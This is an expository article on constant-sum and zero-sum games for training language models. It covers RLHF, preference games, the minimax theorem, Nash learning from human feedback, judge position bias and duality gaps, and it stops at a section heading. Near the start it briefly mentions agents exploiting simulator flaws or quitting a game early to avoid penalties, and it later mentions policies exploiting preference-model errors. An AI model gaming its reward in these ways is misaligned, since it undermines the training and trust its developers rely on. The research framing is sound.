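# Zero-sum and constant-sum rewards for two language-model players

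## What does it mean for two language models to have zero-sum rewards?

In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Two-person poker is an example, since one player wins exactly the money the other loses. John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928, and researchers now use them to train language models by setting two models, or two copies of one model, against each other. A judge or a set of rules decides which side did better, and the two sides receive rewards that always add up to the same total. Training pushes each model to increase its own reward, which also lowers the other's.

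The opponent is the unusual part. Most training on human judgements involves one model, which maximises a score.

### One model and a learned score

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ and draws its answer from that distribution. This makes the model a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. A *reward* is a number attached to an outcome, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more probable.

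A programmer can write down the reward for chess, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, and hand-written substitutes tend to go wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that exploited flaws in a simulator or quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the reward from people's judgements. The survey traces RLHF to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours. Later researchers often cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the seminal one.

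The standard pipeline, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, begins with comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model* $r(x,y)$, a function that gives a single response a numerical score. To get from comparisons to scores they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

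$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 0.85 gives about 0.70, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable, which amounts to minimising the sum of

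$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. If the model gives the preferred response a lead of 0.85, that comparison adds 0.36 to the loss. If it gives the same lead to the wrong response, the comparison adds 1.21.

In the last step the policy itself changes, so as to maximise the learned score minus a penalty:

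$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

$D$ is the distribution of prompts. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the one that existed before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this *KL penalty*. The penalty is used because annotators have compared only a tiny share of possible responses, and a policy that drifts far from the reference soon produces text that the reward model can't score reliably.

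If the policy could take any form, the best one would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, and one scores 0.85 higher than the other. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 70 per cent when $\tau = 1$ and more than 99.9 per cent when $\tau = 0.1$. A weak penalty therefore magnifies small differences in score, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it magnifies small errors in the same way.

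### Rewards that depend on an opponent

In this pipeline, the score of a response depends only on the prompt and the response, whereas in a game it also depends on what another player does. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes a two-player game by listing the actions open to each player and, for every pair of actions $(a_1, a_2)$, a payoff $u_1(a_1,a_2)$ to the first player and $u_2(a_1,a_2)$ to the second. Whether the game is zero-sum depends on how these two payoffs are related.

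A game is *constant-sum* if there is a number $c$ such that $u_1 + u_2 = c$ for every pair of actions, and *zero-sum* if $c = 0$. A game is *general-sum* if the sum can vary between outcomes, so that both players can gain or both can lose. The Prisoner's Dilemma is general-sum because two prisoners who both stay silent serve less total time than two who both confess.

Being zero-sum is separate from being symmetric. A game is *symmetric* if swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs: $u_1(a,b) = u_2(b,a)$. Rock, Paper, Scissors is both zero-sum and symmetric, while the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric but not zero-sum. In Matching Pennies, each player shows a coin, and one player wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. This game is zero-sum but not symmetric, because swapping the players' actions doesn't change who wins.

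In a constant-sum game, the two models' rewards always add up to the same constant $c$. Subtracting $c/2$ from each reward makes the game zero-sum without changing either model's incentives. For example, suppose a judge compares an answer from each model and prefers the first with probability 0.7. If each model's reward is the probability that the judge prefers its answer, the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each gives +0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0. The subtraction is the same whatever either model writes, so an answer that scored 0.1 more than its alternative still scores 0.1 more.

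Shoham and Leyton-Brown get this from utility theory, in which adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change the player's preferences. It also holds for training by gradient steps. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard fact that subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the learner's own actions, such as one half, from the reward doesn't change the expected update.

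Papers use "zero-sum" and "constant-sum" loosely, though the choice of term makes little difference. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies "zero-sum" to a game whose payoffs are win rates between 0 and 1. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms and subtract one half from each payoff to make the game zero-sum.

The total reward must be the same for every outcome. If the judge could reject both answers and give neither a reward, or add a politeness bonus that both models can earn, the total would vary and the game would be general-sum. With a fixed total, no outcome is better than another for both players, so they have nothing to gain from making a deal. The idea is meaningful only for games with exactly two players. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that with more players allowed, any game can be made zero-sum by adding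 a dummy player who does nothing and whose reward cancels the others' total.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

A player who always takes the same action uses a *pure strategy*, and one who samples an action from a probability distribution uses a *mixed strategy*. A language model that samples its responses plays a mixed strategy, since its policy assigns a probability to each response.

Randomising can help a player, as a small betting game in Karlin and Peres's textbook *Game Theory, Alive* shows. Hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. The table gives Chooser's winnings, which are also Hider's losses.

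| | One coin in the left hand | Two coins in the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

Suppose both players use pure strategies. If Chooser has to announce a hand first, Hider leaves that hand empty and Chooser gets 0. If Hider has to reveal the coins first, the best Hider can do is lose 1. Whoever goes second therefore has the advantage. Now suppose Chooser picks left with probability 2/3. Chooser wins 1 two times in three against the single coin and 2 one time in three against the pair, which is an average of 2/3 either way. Hider can likewise hold the average loss to 2/3 by hiding the single coin with probability 2/3, so going second no longer gives an advantage.

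A *best response* is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the other player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The two-thirds strategies form a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

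### The minimax theorem

Write the first player's payoffs in a zero-sum game as a matrix $A$, with a row for each of the first player's actions and a column for each of the second's. If the players use mixed strategies $p$ and $q$, the first player's expected payoff is $p^{\top} A q$, and the second player's is the negative of that. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is the equation

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} A q \;=\; V \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} A q$$

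The most that the first player can guarantee itself equals the least to which the second player can hold it. This number $V$ is the *value* of the game, which is 2/3 in the coin game. On the left side of the equation, the first player commits to its probabilities and the second responds. On the right, the second player commits first. Going second never hurts, so the left side cannot exceed the right. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal when players can use mixed strategies. A player can therefore publish its probabilities in advance without doing worse, as long as it keeps the actual draw secret.

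Equilibria have unusually strong properties in zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy secures the game's value, $V$, against every opponent, however it plays. All equilibria give the same payoffs. Any pair of cautious strategies, one for each player, is an equilibrium, so the players do not have to coordinate on which equilibrium to play. If the game is also symmetric, its value is 0, or one half when the payoffs are win probabilities.

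For language models, the theorem covers the set of all probability distributions over responses of bounded length, because there are finitely many such responses. It doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, since the proof relies on the expected payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, and a win rate is far from linear in a model's weights. The existence of an equilibrium policy therefore doesn't guarantee that gradient training will reach it.

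In general-sum games, a player's best guaranteed payoff may differ from its equilibrium payoff. The guarantee still exists, because the minimax theorem applies to that player's payoffs alone. But the proof that the two are equal relies on an opponent who maximises its own payoff also minimising the player's, which need not happen when the payoffs don't add up to a constant. An opponent pursuing its own interests may do the player much less harm than a malicious one would.

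*Game Theory, Alive* has an example with a driver and a parking inspector, with the driver's payoff first in each cell.

| | Inspector stays away | Inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Driver parks legally | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Driver parks illegally | 10, −10 | −90, −6 |

A cautious driver parks legally, which guarantees a payoff of 0, and a cautious inspector checks, which guarantees at least −6. These choices are not an equilibrium because if the driver always parks legally, the inspector does better by not checking, and then the driver does better by parking illegally. In equilibrium, the driver parks legally 80 per cent of the time and the inspector checks 10 per cent of the time. The inspector's average payoff is then −2, well above the −6 guaranteed by checking.

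General-sum games can also have several equilibria with very different rewards. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can hunt a stag together or each hunt a hare. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium that gives each hunter a reward of 1, and both hunting the stag is an equilibrium that gives each a reward of 4. In such a game, "train the models to equilibrium" doesn't specify which equilibrium to reach, and a training run could settle on the worse one.

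### Where the rewards come from

Researchers use constant-sum rewards for language models in three main ways. One is preference learning, where two policies answer the same prompt and a learned function, called a *preference model*, gives the probability that the first answer is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives one policy that probability as its reward and the other policy one minus that probability. Both policies have the same task, so the game is symmetric.

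Other games give the models different roles. In safety training, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful text and a defender answers them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model play both roles and gives each role its own reward, based on the outcome of the exchange plus some shaping terms. Such a game is zero-sum only if the shaping terms cancel too. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a zero-sum game between players with different roles. One policy looks for comparisons on which several preference models agree, and the other looks for comparisons on which they disagree.

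The last use is in ordinary games, where the rules decide who has won. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a single model to play both sides of games such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, a very small form of poker, and one side's reward is always the negative of the other's. Li and colleagues do the same with games written by a language model, using rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The minimax theorem applies equally to all of these payoffs, but some are more trustworthy than others. A preference model estimates human judgement, and Formenti and colleagues start from the worry that a policy can exploit its errors during training. A game engine leaves less room for such exploitation, but its code may run and still implement a different game from the one its designer described. Li and colleagues therefore have a second model program each new game independently, and they discard the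 game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes.

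## How is preference learning set up as a constant-sum game?

The preference game uses the same comparisons as RLHF, but fits a preference model to them instead of a reward model. The preference model of Munos and colleagues takes the prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ directly. Because it is not limited to differences between two scores, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

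Munos and colleagues build their preference model from a language model. A prompt presents a text and two summaries and asks the model to output 1 or 2 for the better one. They pass the model's raw output for a single token through the logistic function to get a probability, and train on 92,820 human comparisons so that the summary the person chose gets a high probability. On test comparisons where the human raters had been confident, the version with 3 billion parameters agreed with them about 78 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. The payoffs of the game are therefore estimates with a sizeable error rate.

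### From responses to policies

Munos and colleagues give a small example with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses $y_3, y_1, y_2$ from best to worst, another ranks them $y_2, y_3, y_1$, and the last ranks them $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Two of the three people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Each person is consistent, yet the group's preferences go round in a circle. With one row and one column for each response, the preference model is the matrix

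$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/2 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 1/3 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a random person prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$.

The comparison extends to policies by averaging. Draw one response from each policy and take the expected preference:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) = \sum_{y, y'} \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi'(y' \mid x)\, P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \pi^{\top} P\, \pi'$$

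Suppose one policy always answers $y_1$, while the other answers $y_2$ three-quarters of the time and $y_3$ otherwise. The first policy wins with probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac13$, or about 58 per cent. Averaging this win probability over prompts drawn from $D$ gives a single number $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for each pair of policies.

Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

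$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This objective describes the game in which one player receives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ and the other receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$.

### Why the value is one half

So far the game is constant-sum by decree, because the second player simply gets whatever the first player doesn't. Symmetry needs a further assumption, which is that the preference model gives consistent answers when the responses trade places:

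$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$$

In matrix form this is $P + P^{\top} = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where every entry of the right-hand side is 1. The example satisfies it because every 2/3 has a 1/3 in the mirror-image position and the diagonal entries are one half. Human choices satisfy it too if people must choose one response or if a tie counts as half a win for each. The second player's reward $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$ therefore equals $P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, so both players have the same task.

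It also fixes what any policy scores against itself. A number equals its own transpose, so $\pi^{\top} P \pi = \pi^{\top} P^{\top} \pi$, and therefore

$$\pi^{\top} P\, \pi = \tfrac12\, \pi^{\top} (P + P^{\top})\, \pi = \tfrac12\, (\mathbf{1}^{\top} \pi)^2 = \tfrac12$$

The last step uses the fact that a policy's probabilities add up to 1. The opponent can copy any policy the first player commits to and limit the first player's win rate to one half, so the max-min value is at most one half. If the opponent commits first, the first player can copy the opponent's policy, so the min-max value is at least one half. These two values are equal by the minimax theorem, so the value of the game is one half, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent.

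### Why one policy is enough

Developers need to train only one policy, even though an equilibrium consists of two. Suppose $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is an equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so $(\pi_2, \pi_1)$ is also an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in a constant-sum game are interchangeable, so $(\pi_1, \pi_1)$ is an equilibrium too.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can use the game's symmetry to store only one copy of the model instead of two. Suppose two copies start out identical and use the same update rule. At the first step, each copy faces the same opponent and, because the game is symmetric, gets the same feedback. Both then make the same update, so they remain identical at the second step and at every step after it.

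Symmetry keeps the copies identical, but it doesn't by itself lead them to an equilibrium. The proof also relies on the fact that, in a zero-sum game, the average of all the policies played so far approaches an equilibrium if each player's update rule has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks to zero. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make a similar point using equations in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. An equilibrium normally requires two conditions, each involving the other player's policy, and the identity $P + P^{\top} = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ reduces them to one condition on one policy.

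This saves considerable memory when each player has billions of parameters. Swamy and colleagues add that training two separate models against each other is notoriously unstable, and suggest that this instability and the memory required may explain why researchers had rarely used such games in practice.

### Judges that favour a position

A neural network judge is not guaranteed to satisfy the identity, because the order in which it reads the two answers can affect its verdict. Let $J(a,b)$ be the probability that the judge picks $a$ when $a$ comes first and $b$ second. Suppose $J(a,b) = 0.75$ and $J(b,a) = 0.45$. Each answer is then more likely to be picked when it comes first, and the two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

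The harm from the judge's position bias depends on how the trainer computes the rewards. If the trainer always puts the first player's answer first and gives the second player 1 minus the first player's reward, the rewards still add up to 1, but the game is no longer symmetric. The first player has an advantage, two copies of one policy don't score one half each, and the argument for training a single policy fails. If the trainer instead computes each player's reward with that player's own answer first, neither player has an advantage, but the rewards add up to 1.2 for this pair and perhaps 1.05 for another. The game is then general-sum, and both players can gain by steering towards pairs on which the judge's bias is large.

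Biases of this size are common. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. The share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The direction of the bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and picked whichever came second in 273 of the 329 cases where its verdict depended on the order. A fixed correction in favour of the second answer would therefore increase the bias on some tasks.

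Asking the judge twice works in either direction. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which found inconsistent verdicts on 25 to 76 per cent of pairs for three models, puts every pair to the judge in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts gives

$$\bar P(a \succ b) = \tfrac12 \big[\, J(a,b) + 1 - J(b,a) \,\big]$$

In the example, $\bar P(a \succ b)$ is 0.65 and $\bar P(b \succ a)$ is 0.35. The sum $\bar P(a \succ b) + \bar P(b \succ a)$ now equals 1 for any judge, however biased, because each $J$ appears in it once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Choosing the order at random for each comparison gives the same reward on average with half as many calls to the judge, but the reward is noisier.

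Averaging over both answer orders makes the game constant-sum, but it adds no information about which answer is better. If a judge always picks the first answer, $\bar P$ is one half for every pair, so all policies tie and every policy is an equilibrium.

### Adding the KL penalty

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the game for the same reason as in RLHF. They write the reference policy as $\mu$, subtract the first player's penalty from its payoff and add the opponent's:

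$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu)$$

Each KL term is an average over prompts. Suppose the first player wins with probability 0.6 and has a penalty of 0.05, while the second player's penalty is 0.02. The first player receives $0.6 - 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.57$ and the second receives $0.4 - 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.43$, so the two payoffs still add up to 1.

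Adding the opponent's penalty for drifting from the reference policy to each player's reward keeps the total constant, so the theory of constant-sum games applies. This bonus doesn't affect which policy is a player's best response, because for a given opponent it is the same whatever the player does. Munos and colleagues use this in their proof by switching to a version in which each player's reward is reduced by its own penalty and the opponent's penalty is not added. In the example, the players would then receive 0.55 and 0.38. The total is no longer constant, since it falls as the players drift, but every best response is the same as before, and so is the equilibrium.

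The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. It makes a policy's payoff against a fixed opponent strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, so only one policy can be best, whereas without the penalty the payoff is linear and several policies can tie. If there were two different equilibria, their strategies would be interchangeable, so two different policies would both be best responses to the same opponent, which the penalty rules out. Since a symmetric equilibrium exists, both players use the same policy in the unique equilibrium.

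Without a penalty, ties can give the game more than one equilibrium, although Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe such cases as negligible among all possible sets of votes. These cases never occur with an odd number of voters and no indifference. They may be more common with language models than in elections. For example, if two responses differ only by a space that the judge ignores, an equilibrium without the penalty can split their combined probability in any proportion. The penalty fixes the split at the reference policy's proportion.

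### The equilibrium condition

Finding a best response to a fixed opponent $\pi'$ is the same problem as the last step of RLHF, with the win rate $P(y \succ \pi' \mid x)$ in place of the learned score. The solution is therefore proportional to $\mu(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi' \mid x)/\tau}$. At equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, so taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \mu(y \mid x) + \frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\tau} + c(x)$$

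The constant $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the win rates form the vector $P\pi^*$, and Horwitz and colleagues write the condition as $\theta^* = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + P\pi^*/\tau$, where $\theta$ is the log-probabilities up to a constant. They use $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. They identify the solution as a *quantal response equilibrium*, an older idea from game theory in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

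The policy appears on both sides of the equation because a response's win rate depends on what it competes with. For the three responses in a circle, with a reference policy that gives them probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent and $\tau = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are about 47.5, 17.3 and 35.2 per cent. Response $y_3$ gains most because it beats $y_1$, which is still the most common answer. But as $y_3$ becomes more common and $y_1$ less so, the advantage of $y_3$ shrinks, and the probabilities settle where the two sides of the equation are equal.

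With only two responses the circularity disappears, so the strength of the penalty is easy to see. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer one response and the reference policy gives each response equal probability. The win rates of the two responses then differ by 0.2 against any opponent. The equilibrium gives the better response a probability of 55 per cent when $\tau = 1$ and 88 per cent when $\tau = 0.1$. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model would give it 70 per cent when $\tau = 1$. The same $\tau$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference in the preference game, where win rates can never differ by more than 1. Munos and colleagues tested a range of weights for each method and chose 0.008 for the games and 0.05 for the RLHF baseline.

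### Where the formulation came from

Germain Kreweras proposed this game in 1965 as a way to choose among candidates when majority preferences form a cycle, and Peter Fishburn arrived at it independently in 1984. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, describe the resulting voting rule, the *maximal lottery*. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, and the payoff for candidate $a$ against candidate $b$ is the margin between them, meaning the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of this game, which assigns a probability to each candidate. Each margin equals $2P - 1$, so the equilibria are those of the preference game without a KL penalty. Voting theorists also use the constant-sum version. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) calls it the Condorcet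 game and gives its value as one half.

A search engine has to learn the margins by showing people results, whereas an election supplies them all at once. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) study a learner that repeatedly picks two actions, such as two rankings of documents, and observes only which one wins. Earlier work had mostly assumed that some action beats all others. Dudík and colleagues drop that assumption and aim for a *von Neumann winner*, a randomised choice that beats or ties every alternative. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. They also let the choice depend on context, such as a user's query, by treating each whole policy as a single action in an enormous matrix. Each entry in the matrix is the result of one policy against another, averaged over contexts. A preference game between language models has the same structure, with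 prompts as the contexts.

Swamy and colleagues call the idea the *minimax winner*, use payoffs of $2P - 1$, and extend it from single choices to sequences of actions. Their experiments use simulated control tasks rather than language models. Munos and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023, apply the game to language models and add the KL penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the language-model methods approximate Fishburn's voting rule.

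### Conversations with several turns

In the game of Munos and colleagues, each player writes one response and the judge compares the two. Replies within a conversation are harder to compare, because their benefits may appear several turns later. If a user asks a vague question, for example, a direct answer may look better than a request for details, even if the request would lead to a better conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has the judge compare two finished conversations that began with the same prompt.

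Each policy holds its own conversation with a separate simulated user, who is part of the environment and not a player. The policies interact only through the judge's comparison of their transcripts. The payoff is the probability that the judge prefers one transcript to the other, so the two players' payoffs still sum to one and the value of the game is still one half. The penalty also carries over, but it now measures how far the two policies' distributions over whole conversations differ. Both distributions contain the same probabilities for the user's replies, so these cancel in the ratio and leave the expected sum of the ordinary KL penalties at each turn. Lang and colleagues prove that this game also has exactly one equilibrium.

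To improve a policy turn by turn, they need to know how much a particular reply contributes to the final verdict. If $s$ is the conversation so far and $y$ a possible reply, they define its value as

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, P(s_{\mathrm{end}} \succ \pi') - \tau \sum_{h} \mathrm{KL}_h(\pi \,\|\, \mu) \;\Big|\; s, y \,\Big]$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the finished conversation when $\pi$ continues after $y$, and the sum runs over the turns from $s$ onwards. The comparison policy $\pi'$ starts again from the original prompt, not from $s$. A reply is therefore good only if it leads to a better conversation than those $\pi'$ would have had from the beginning, including ones that would never have reached $s$. Lang and colleagues prove that improving each reply by this measure improves the policy's result in the whole game.

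They tested the approach on dialogues in which one model teaches a topic to another that plays a student. A policy trained in the game on whole conversations beat one trained in the game on single-turn comparisons 72 per cent of the time. When both policies were trained with RLHF instead, the one trained on whole conversations won 60 per cent of the time. Language models replaced people throughout, both as students and as judges. The prompt for the judge that labelled the training data asks it not to let the order of the conversations affect its answer, but this request can't guarantee that the identity the game depends on will hold.

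## What does the equilibrium of a preference game guarantee?

The previous section used the minimax theorem to show that an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, as measured by the preference model. The same result follows directly from the definition of an equilibrium. Let $(\pi^*, \pi^*)$ be an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. The opponent can't gain by switching from $\pi^*$ to another policy $\pi$, and in a constant-sum game this means the switch can't lower the first player's win rate:

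$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \;\ge\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac12$$

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) call this property *robust alignment* in *COMAL*. They consider only rivals whose responses the initial model could have produced.

Conversely, any policy that wins at least half the time against every rival is an equilibrium policy. No rival can win more than half the time against it, and a copy of it wins exactly half the time, so the policy is a best response to itself.

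The guarantee limits how badly the policy can do against a strong opponent, but it doesn't ensure a win rate above one half against a weak one.

### Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable

The case for training a single policy relied on the fact that if $(\pi, \pi')$ is an equilibrium, $(\pi, \pi)$ is one too. Liu and colleagues prove this for the preference game, and the argument needs only that each player can copy the other. The first player could copy $\pi'$ and score one half, so its equilibrium strategy $\pi$ must score at least that much, which means $P(\pi \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12$. The second player could copy $\pi$ and limit the first player to one half, so $P(\pi \succ \pi') \le \tfrac12$, and the two policies tie.

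Because $\pi'$ is a best response to $\pi$, no policy beats $\pi$ more often than $\pi'$ does. Since $\pi'$ wins only half the time, $\pi$ wins at least half the time against every policy, so $(\pi, \pi)$ is an equilibrium. The same reasoning with the players swapped shows that $(\pi', \pi')$ is also an equilibrium.

If two training runs reach different equilibrium policies, the guarantee therefore holds whichever one a developer keeps. It also holds for a mixture of the two, because the mixture's win rate against any rival is an average of two numbers that are both at least one half.

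### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far a policy falls short. The usual one is the *duality gap*, which Cai and colleagues define as

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} P(\pi_1 \succ \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} P(\pi \succ \pi_2)$$

The first term is the best win rate any rival achieves against $\pi$, and the second is the worst win rate $\pi$ suffers. In a symmetric game these describe the same contest from opposite sides, so the formula simplifies to

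$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = 2 \max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - 1$$

A gap of 0.1 means the strongest rival wins 55 per cent of the time. More generally, a policy with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ wins at least $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$ of the time against any rival, and Cai and colleagues call it an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash policy. The gap is never negative. Cai and colleagues write that it is zero only at $\pi^*$, which assumes the game has only one equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) allows for several equilibria and states that the gap is zero exactly when the policy is one of them.

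The gap is easy to compute from a small table of preferences. A win rate is linear in the rival's probabilities, so no mix of responses is a stronger rival than the best single response, and it's enough to check the responses one at a time. For a language model, this would mean searching all possible texts for each prompt. Testing against a handful of rivals gives a lower bound on the gap, since an untested rival might do better.

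A model's win rate against itself is no help here, since it is always one half.

### A worked example

Munos and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with three groups of people, who each care about only one comparison and are indifferent about the other two. The first group prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, and the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$. The group sizes depend on a number $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon = 0.06$, the first group makes up 27.3 per cent of the population and the other two make up 36.3 per cent each.

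An indifferent person counts as half a vote for each side, so the probability that a random person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is $0.273 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.727 = 0.637$. The same calculation gives 0.682 for both $y_1$ over $y_3$ and $y_3$ over $y_2$, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues find that the equilibrium policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$ each and $y_3$ a probability of $\tfrac13 - \epsilon$. Here, these probabilities are 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273. The table shows how often the response in each row wins.

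| | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ | Against the equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.500 | 0.363 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| $y_2$ | 0.637 | 0.500 | 0.318 | 0.500 |
| $y_3$ | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column is an average of the other three, weighted by the equilibrium probabilities. For $y_1$ it is

$$0.363 \cdot 0.500 + 0.363 \cdot 0.363 + 0.273 \cdot 0.682 = 0.182 + 0.132 + 0.186 = 0.500$$

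No response scores more than one half, so no mixture of responses does either, which confirms the equilibrium. The responses the policy uses must all score exactly one half, because their average in the last column is the policy's win rate against itself, which is one half. If one of them scored below one half, another would have to score above it.

In this example, a model trained to maximise a Bradley-Terry reward would always answer $y_1$. A rival that always answers $y_2$ would beat it with probability 0.637, so the duality gap is 0.273. If the model instead chose among the three responses uniformly at random, the best rival would always answer $y_1$ and win with probability only 0.515, for a gap of 0.03.

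The equilibrium policy is not guaranteed to get the highest possible score against a particular opponent. In the example, it scores exactly one half against a model that always answers $y_1$, while always answering $y_2$ would score 0.637. The equilibrium policy does not always answer $y_2$ because doing so would lose to $y_3$.

The equilibrium probabilities also don't measure how many people favour each response. Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture is better aligned with the diversity of preferences than a single answer, since each group prefers one of the three responses. But $y_2$ gets a probability of 36.3 per cent, although the group that favours it is the smallest, at 27.3 per cent. A larger group favours $y_3$, which gets a lower probability than $y_2$. In a cycle of three, a response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin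 between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is the smallest, so $y_3$ gets the lowest probability.

### When the policy gives a single answer

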